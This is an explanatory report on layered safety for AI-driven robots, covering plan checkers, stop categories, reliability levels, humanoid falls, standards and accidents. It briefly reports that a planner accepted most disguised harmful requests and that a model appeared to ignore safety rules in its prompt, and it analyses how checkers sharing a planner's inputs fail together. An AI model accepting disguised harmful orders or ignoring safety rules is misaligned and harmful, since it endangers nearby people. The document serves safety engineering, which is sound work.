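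ShieldVLA trains a vision-language-action model (VLA) alongside a second neural network that estimates whether the robot can stay safe. If the estimate is that it can, the VLA learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, the VLA learns only to get back to safety. Averaged over five sets of tasks, ShieldVLA had 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

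This doesn't guarantee that every action is safe either. The second network only estimates V, and it learns from a vision-language model's (VLM's) scores of camera images. Those scores can be wrong, and the finished VLA runs without a separate check. For two of the five sets of tasks, the VLM rated only things like the distance to the nearest obstacle and how much room the robot had. A VLA can't learn from such scores that it shouldn't put bleach in a drink. For indoor tasks, Tayal and Nambi used SafeVLA's broader list, which includes fragile objects and dangerous equipment, but somebody still had to think of each kind of hazard in advance.

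### Guardrails or better judgement

Researchers disagree about how much a robot's safety should depend on the model's own judgement. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that the safety training of chatbots doesn't necessarily carry over to robots, because whether a movement is harmful depends so much on its surroundings. For example, driving to a door is harmless unless the door is an emergency exit and people need to get out. They conclude that robots need external safeguards as well as safety training. Their best evidence is that a planner using GPT-4o refused almost every plain request for harm but accepted 92.3% of the disguised ones. These tests don't show how often a planner from late 2026 would accept disguised requests.

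Others expect more from better reasoning, since no list of rules can cover every hazard in a home. Parada links ER 2's safety to its improved reasoning about the physical world, although she also describes combining such models with traditional physical safety measures. Independent tests give this view some support. The untrained guard in the EnvTrap tests prevented most of the harm. On RoboRisk, without any added checks, Astra and Argon caused far less harm than Luna, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger spatial reasoning may be the reason. However, Luna also knocked things over because it controlled the arm poorly, so part of the gap is not due to judgement.

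The two positions overlap, because RoboGuard also relies on judgement. A language model has to work out that the rule against harm applies to this bottle and this glass, and RoboGuard does much worse when that model doesn't reason first. In addition to this judgement, RoboGuard keeps the user's words away from the model that writes the constraints and uses an ordinary program to enforce those constraints.

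Enforcement still seems necessary because a program can block a command even when the model ignores the safety rules in its prompt. Argon appeared to ignore those rules in some simulated runs, which accounts for part of the 5.80% harm rate that remained with LEASH. But external checks didn't make Luna or Grok safe, and Zhu and colleagues recommend against using either model on a physical robot. The evidence so far favours combining a capable planner with an enforced check over relying on either alone.

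### When the checker shares the planner's mistakes

Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe in 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, harm gets through in

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

of tasks. Now suppose that half of the planner's unsafe plans come from an error in the camera image, which the checker also receives, and that the checker misses all of these. The rate becomes

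0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 5.5%

The checker still prevents nearly half of the harm, but it is much less effective than a separate test of its accuracy would suggest.

A check can work even when it uses the same model as the planner. RoboGuard and the planner it guarded both ran on GPT-4o, yet RoboGuard stopped nearly all of the attacks, because the attacks were in the user's words and RoboGuard's language model never received them. The second check in the fruit-sorting study also stopped most attacks, although it used the same model and the same photograph as the planner. Evidently, a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it gets the proposed plan and the original order in a fresh call.

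A second check helps much less if neither the planner nor the checker has the information it needs. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a system that improves its own working instructions, with a check that accepts a new fact only with a citation to a result from the robot's tools. This keeps out guesses, but the tools reported only the position of the gripper's tip, and part of one finger sat 12 millimetres lower. In seven simulated test runs, that finger touched something it shouldn't have. In six of them, the robot had moved the tip to exactly 12 millimetres above the table, and closing the gripper was enough to make contact. The check could not have accepted a warning about the finger, because no tool reported where it was.

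The humanoid in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* has a similar weakness. Its planner and the program that monitors compliance get their distance readings from the same depth camera, which isn't safety-rated. The robot has to stop if the camera disconnects, but that doesn't help if the camera stays connected and gives the wrong distance to a person.

LEASH's checker is a different model from the planner, but it also relies on the robot's cameras. If someone has poured bleach into an unmarked water bottle, checking the same images again won't reveal it. A second source of information, such as a record of where the robot found the bottle, might. Without one, a designer can add a rule that the robot must never pour an unidentified liquid into anything people drink from, and must ask its owner what the liquid is. That rule only works if the robot treats a clear liquid in a water bottle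 as unidentified, rather than assuming it is water.

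## Stopping a robot safely

Checks on plans and limits on motion sometimes fail, so a robot also needs a way to stop. Cutting the power stops a blender safely, but it can make a walking robot fall on someone. A safe stop leaves a robot in a state where it endangers nobody, and engineers have to work out that state for each kind of robot.

### From the button to standstill

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes what happens when someone presses the red emergency button on one of the company's industrial arms:

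1. The controller commands all the joints to stop.
2. The joints come to rest, and the safety system confirms that they are at a standstill.
3. The system cuts the power to the joints and to the tool at the end of the arm.

This is a category 1 stop under IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The standard has three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

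| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts the power at once | Off |
| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then the system cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The robot brakes under control and holds its position | On |

Category 0 needs the fewest parts to work, so a higher category number doesn't mean a safer stop. But once the power is off, only friction and any mechanical brakes slow the machine, which is why Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls it an uncontrolled stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a halt.

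In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the robot, which is usually quicker and smoother but works only if the motors and their control software still work. Schneider Electric doesn't treat this controlled braking as safety-relevant in itself, so people shouldn't rely on it alone. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume work quickly, but the motors stay powered, so the safety system has to keep checking that the robot isn't moving.

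### Emergency and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a device such as a light curtain or laser scanner triggers a protective stop even if nobody has noticed the danger. Universal Robots calls a protective stop of this kind a safeguard stop.

Universal Robots requires someone to reset the button by hand and restart the robot after an emergency stop on one of its arms. A protective stop only pauses the program. It can happen in every work cycle, and the robot may resume by itself if the site's risk assessment allows it. According to a sensor manual on ManualsHive, ISO 10218-1 permits stop categories 0 or 1 for emergency stops and 1 or 2 for protective stops.

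An emergency button can't replace a protective stop because people react too slowly. If a worker takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to brake. It travels only 10 centimetres if a scanner triggers the stop in 0.1 seconds. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot* rules out using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an emergency stop, each independent of the other.

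The devices that trigger protective stops may not suit a home. Microsoft's rules require a pressure-sensitive safety mat to detect a weight of 30 kilograms, which is low enough to detect adult workers. A toddler weighs about 12 kilograms, so a mat that only just met this rule might not detect one.

### Keeping the model out of the stop circuit

An AI model can send a stop request, as the planner in Gemini Robotics 2 does. But the model may be slow, may be misled by a note on a wall, or may itself be causing the problem.

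Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, added a separate safety computer for this reason. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that this computer, a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), steps in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

A stop circuit can also be simple enough for engineers to work out what every fault would do. For example, the contacts in an emergency button normally stay closed and carry a current. If a wire breaks, the current stops, which has the same effect as pressing the button. By default, a planner crash doesn't stop the robot, which may continue the last movement it was told to make.

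ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades such circuits into five performance levels. Each corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure on average every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
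| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

A failure is dangerous if it leaves the circuit unable to act when somebody needs it. A fault that stops the robot for no reason doesn't count. Industrial robots generally need level d for their stops, along with a structure called Category 3, in which no single fault disables the function. (This category has nothing to do with the three stop categories.)

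Universal Robots gives a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each safety function of its arms. That is less than one failure in 5.6 million hours, or more than 600 years of continuous work. But 10,000 arms that each work 4,000 hours a year run for a total of 40 million hours, so up to seven of them a year could lose a given function. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because a failure could cause an injury only if someone needed the function before anyone found the fault.

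The rates of all the parts in a chain add up. If a light curtain and a separate safety controller each have a rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, connecting them to the arm gives

4.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.08 × 10⁻⁶

Each part is within the range for level d, but the whole chain falls just outside it, in level c.

Testing could not easily show that a neural network is this reliable. To be 95% confident that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, testers would have to run it for about three million hours without one. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only show a rate below about one in 22,000 hours, which is in the range for level a.

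Makers of stop circuits avoid this problem by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of relays, switches and other parts. No equally established method exists for neural networks. Agility is contributing to a technical specification on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### When stopping does harm

When an arm from Universal Robots makes an emergency stop, its tool loses power too. A gripper held shut by a spring will keep its grip, but an electromagnetic gripper holding a steel plate will drop it. Engineers therefore have to consider emergency stops when they choose a gripper.

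An arm can also stop while pressing on someone. Slides by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, list a case in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. If the brakes lock in that position, the emergency stop prevents the arm from pressing harder but doesn't free the person. Somebody has to be able to release the brakes and push the arm away.

A vehicle can become an obstacle when it stops, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco at traffic lights that were out. A wheeled robot in a warehouse is easier to stop safely. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes a robot whose emergency button cuts the power and engages spring-loaded brakes. The brakes hold without power, and the robot doesn't need to balance.

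A humanoid does need to balance, so it needs power to stay upright. If it topples like a rigid rod of height L, its top reaches the floor at a speed of

√(3 · g · L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 28 times the "reduced speed" for industrial robots. It can also hit anyone within 1.7 metres. The protective distance of 1.1 metres calculated earlier for an arm would be too short for this robot, even if it stopped walking in time.

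The third generation of Agility's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but a communication fault between it and the robot made the robot fall. Later versions have the safety PLC on board and perform a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over.

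This helps only if the robot can still balance. If a leg motor has failed, or the fault is in the balance software, a humanoid may fall in a category 1 stop much as it would in a category 0 stop. A category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, doesn't solve the problem either. A standing humanoid constantly makes small movements to stay upright, so its safety system would have to distinguish these from the start of a dangerous movement.

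### A humanoid that sits down

Agility put its earlier robots behind barriers because of these risks. On 15 September 2026 it introduced Digit 5, which is designed to work near people without barriers. The company's announcement says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In a promotional video, the robot drops low when a person comes round a corner.

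Sitting down makes engineering sense because a lower robot has less far to fall and, if its seated position is stable, the safety system can cut the power without toppling it. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

But sitting takes time. If it takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. A robot 1.7 metres tall would have to start sitting when the person is 4.9 metres away, plus however far they walk before it detects them, to be seated before they come within falling range. That may be possible in an open hall, but at a blind corner the robot may not see anyone until they are much closer.

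Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety". Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, explained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that a cooperatively safe robot can share a space with people but doesn't handle an object at the same time as a person. She said no humanoid had reached this standard and that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop. She added that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, which doesn't suit a humanoid whose job is to pick things up.

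Almost everything public about Digit 5's safety comes from its maker. The announcement, as quoted in the press, doesn't establish how often the robot fails to detect a person, how long it takes to sit or whether it ever falls while doing so. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines, and a bigger safety risk.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

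No international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes one in preparation, ISO 25785-1. It will apply to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else.

The text is now a committee draft, so experts are still commenting on it, and a wider vote and final approval have to follow. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), written by a participant in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear around mid-2028. A separate second part will cover how to install such robots for particular jobs. According to Novanta, the group wants to define safe outcomes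 and let makers decide how to achieve them.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out household robots, robots controlled entirely by a person, and the hazards of loads such as acids or molten metal. A humanoid that works in a home kitchen or performs at a fair would therefore not be covered.

China may move faster. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the industry ministry opened a consultation in early December on whether to start projects for mandatory national humanoid standards, including separate standards for mechanical and electrical safety. The detailed requirements don't exist yet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

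### Six layers in one robot

A robot can have up to six layers of protection, from the model refusing a dangerous order to a wall between the robot and people. The table compares all six with what Agility has described for its Digit robots that work behind barriers.

| Layer | In Digit, as Agility describes it | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Not mentioned | None mentioned |
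| Check on plans | Not mentioned | None mentioned |
| Motion filter | Not mentioned as a separate layer | None mentioned |
| Protective stop | Safety PLC and category 1 stop | Stated to meet level d |
| Emergency button | Button on the robot, control pendant for staff | None mentioned for the button itself |
| Physical separation | Barriers around the work area | Part of an evaluated site |

The missing layers may matter little for this robot. Its main job has been moving plastic bins, so it has few chances to receive a dangerous order or make a dangerous plan. The barriers also protect people whatever the robot does, as long as the barriers hold and everyone stays outside them.

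Level d in the table comes from a company's statement about its safety PLC, reported by The Robot Report, and does not certify the whole robot. A test laboratory recognised by OSHA evaluated Digit at a customer's warehouse, but the model was earlier than Digit 5. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* presents this evaluation as proof that the robot is ready for real work, but acknowledges that such evaluations each apply to only one site.

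TÜV Rheinland, an independent German testing company, has certified the safety functions of Universal Robots' arms, including both kinds of stop, to level d with a Category 3 structure. No comparable certificate appears to exist for a model's refusals or for the plan checks in RoboGuard and LEASH, which researchers have tested only in experiments. Google DeepMind says its models' ability to stop for people is not safety-rated.

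Digit 5's person detection has to replace the barriers. It runs on a computing platform from the chip maker NVIDIA. Several certification bodies recognise NVIDIA's inspection laboratory as part of their own process, which may make approval easier but doesn't certify Digit 5.

### Failures with a shared cause

Shared mistakes weaken three layers even more than they weaken a planner and its checker. Suppose that three layers each fail once in every 100 times they have to act. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

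0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. A robot that had to stop for a person ten times a day would fail to do so about once every 270 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a dirty camera on which they all depend. If p is the failure rate of one layer and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the probability that all three fail is roughly

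β · p + ((1 − β) · p)³ = 0.0005 + 0.0000009

That is about once in 2,000, or once every 200 days for the same robot. The shared cause makes the system fail 500 times as often and accounts for more than 99% of the remaining failures.

A fourth layer that used the same camera would hardly change this result. A fourth layer that failed just as often, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the rate to about one in 200,000. Halving the share of failures that the layers have in common would halve the rate. Giving an existing layer its own sensor is therefore often better than adding another check.

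By this reasoning, Digit 5's three responses to people (avoiding them, stopping and sitting) don't count as three layers, because they all depend on detecting the person first, whereas a plexiglass wall doesn't. Agility describes multiple sensor technologies, so the robot may still detect people if one lens is dirty, but a mistake in the software that combines the sensors' data could disable all three responses.

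An intruder can also make several safeguards fail at once. Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, told American senators that security researchers had found a flaw allowing remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid. Shelton co-founded Agility, which competes with the Chinese makers. Still, anyone who takes control of a robot's main computer could switch off the model's refusals, the plan check and the motion filter if they all run there, but a stop button with its own wiring would still work.

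### Two accidents

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, China. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing a pre-programmed kung fu routine. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that, according to the organisers, the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. In March, another humanoid had hit a child in the face during a dance show, also without serious injury.

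The first two layers would probably not have helped in Urumqi. Nobody gave the robot a dangerous order, and the routine was harmless unless someone stood nearby. The clearest failure was physical separation, because the boy was within reach of the robot's leg. A fence or a supervised empty zone around the robot would probably have prevented the kick.

A protective stop might have helped if it had reacted before the kick began. An operator with an emergency button would probably have been too late, since a foot moving at 5 metres per second covers a metre in 0.2 seconds. Cutting the power mid-kick could also have made the robot, which weighs more than 30 kilograms, fall towards the boy. Kowal's report doesn't establish whether there was a barrier, whether anyone was holding a stop button, or whether the robot had a working way to detect people. The movements were pre-programmed, so the accident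 isn't evidence of how AI models behave.

Barriers can also fail to protect a worker who is already inside them. On 5 February 2019, an American worker troubleshooting a laser went inside a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robot arm then struck the worker, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which relies on a single OSHA document.

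An interlock normally prevents a machine from running while its door is open, but it doesn't detect whether someone is inside, so this one may have worked as designed. A sensor inside the machine, or a lock that kept the power off while someone was working there, could have prevented the machine from running with someone inside. The summary doesn't specify whether closing the door restarted the arm, whether the machine was in a maintenance mode, or whether an emergency button was within the worker's reach.
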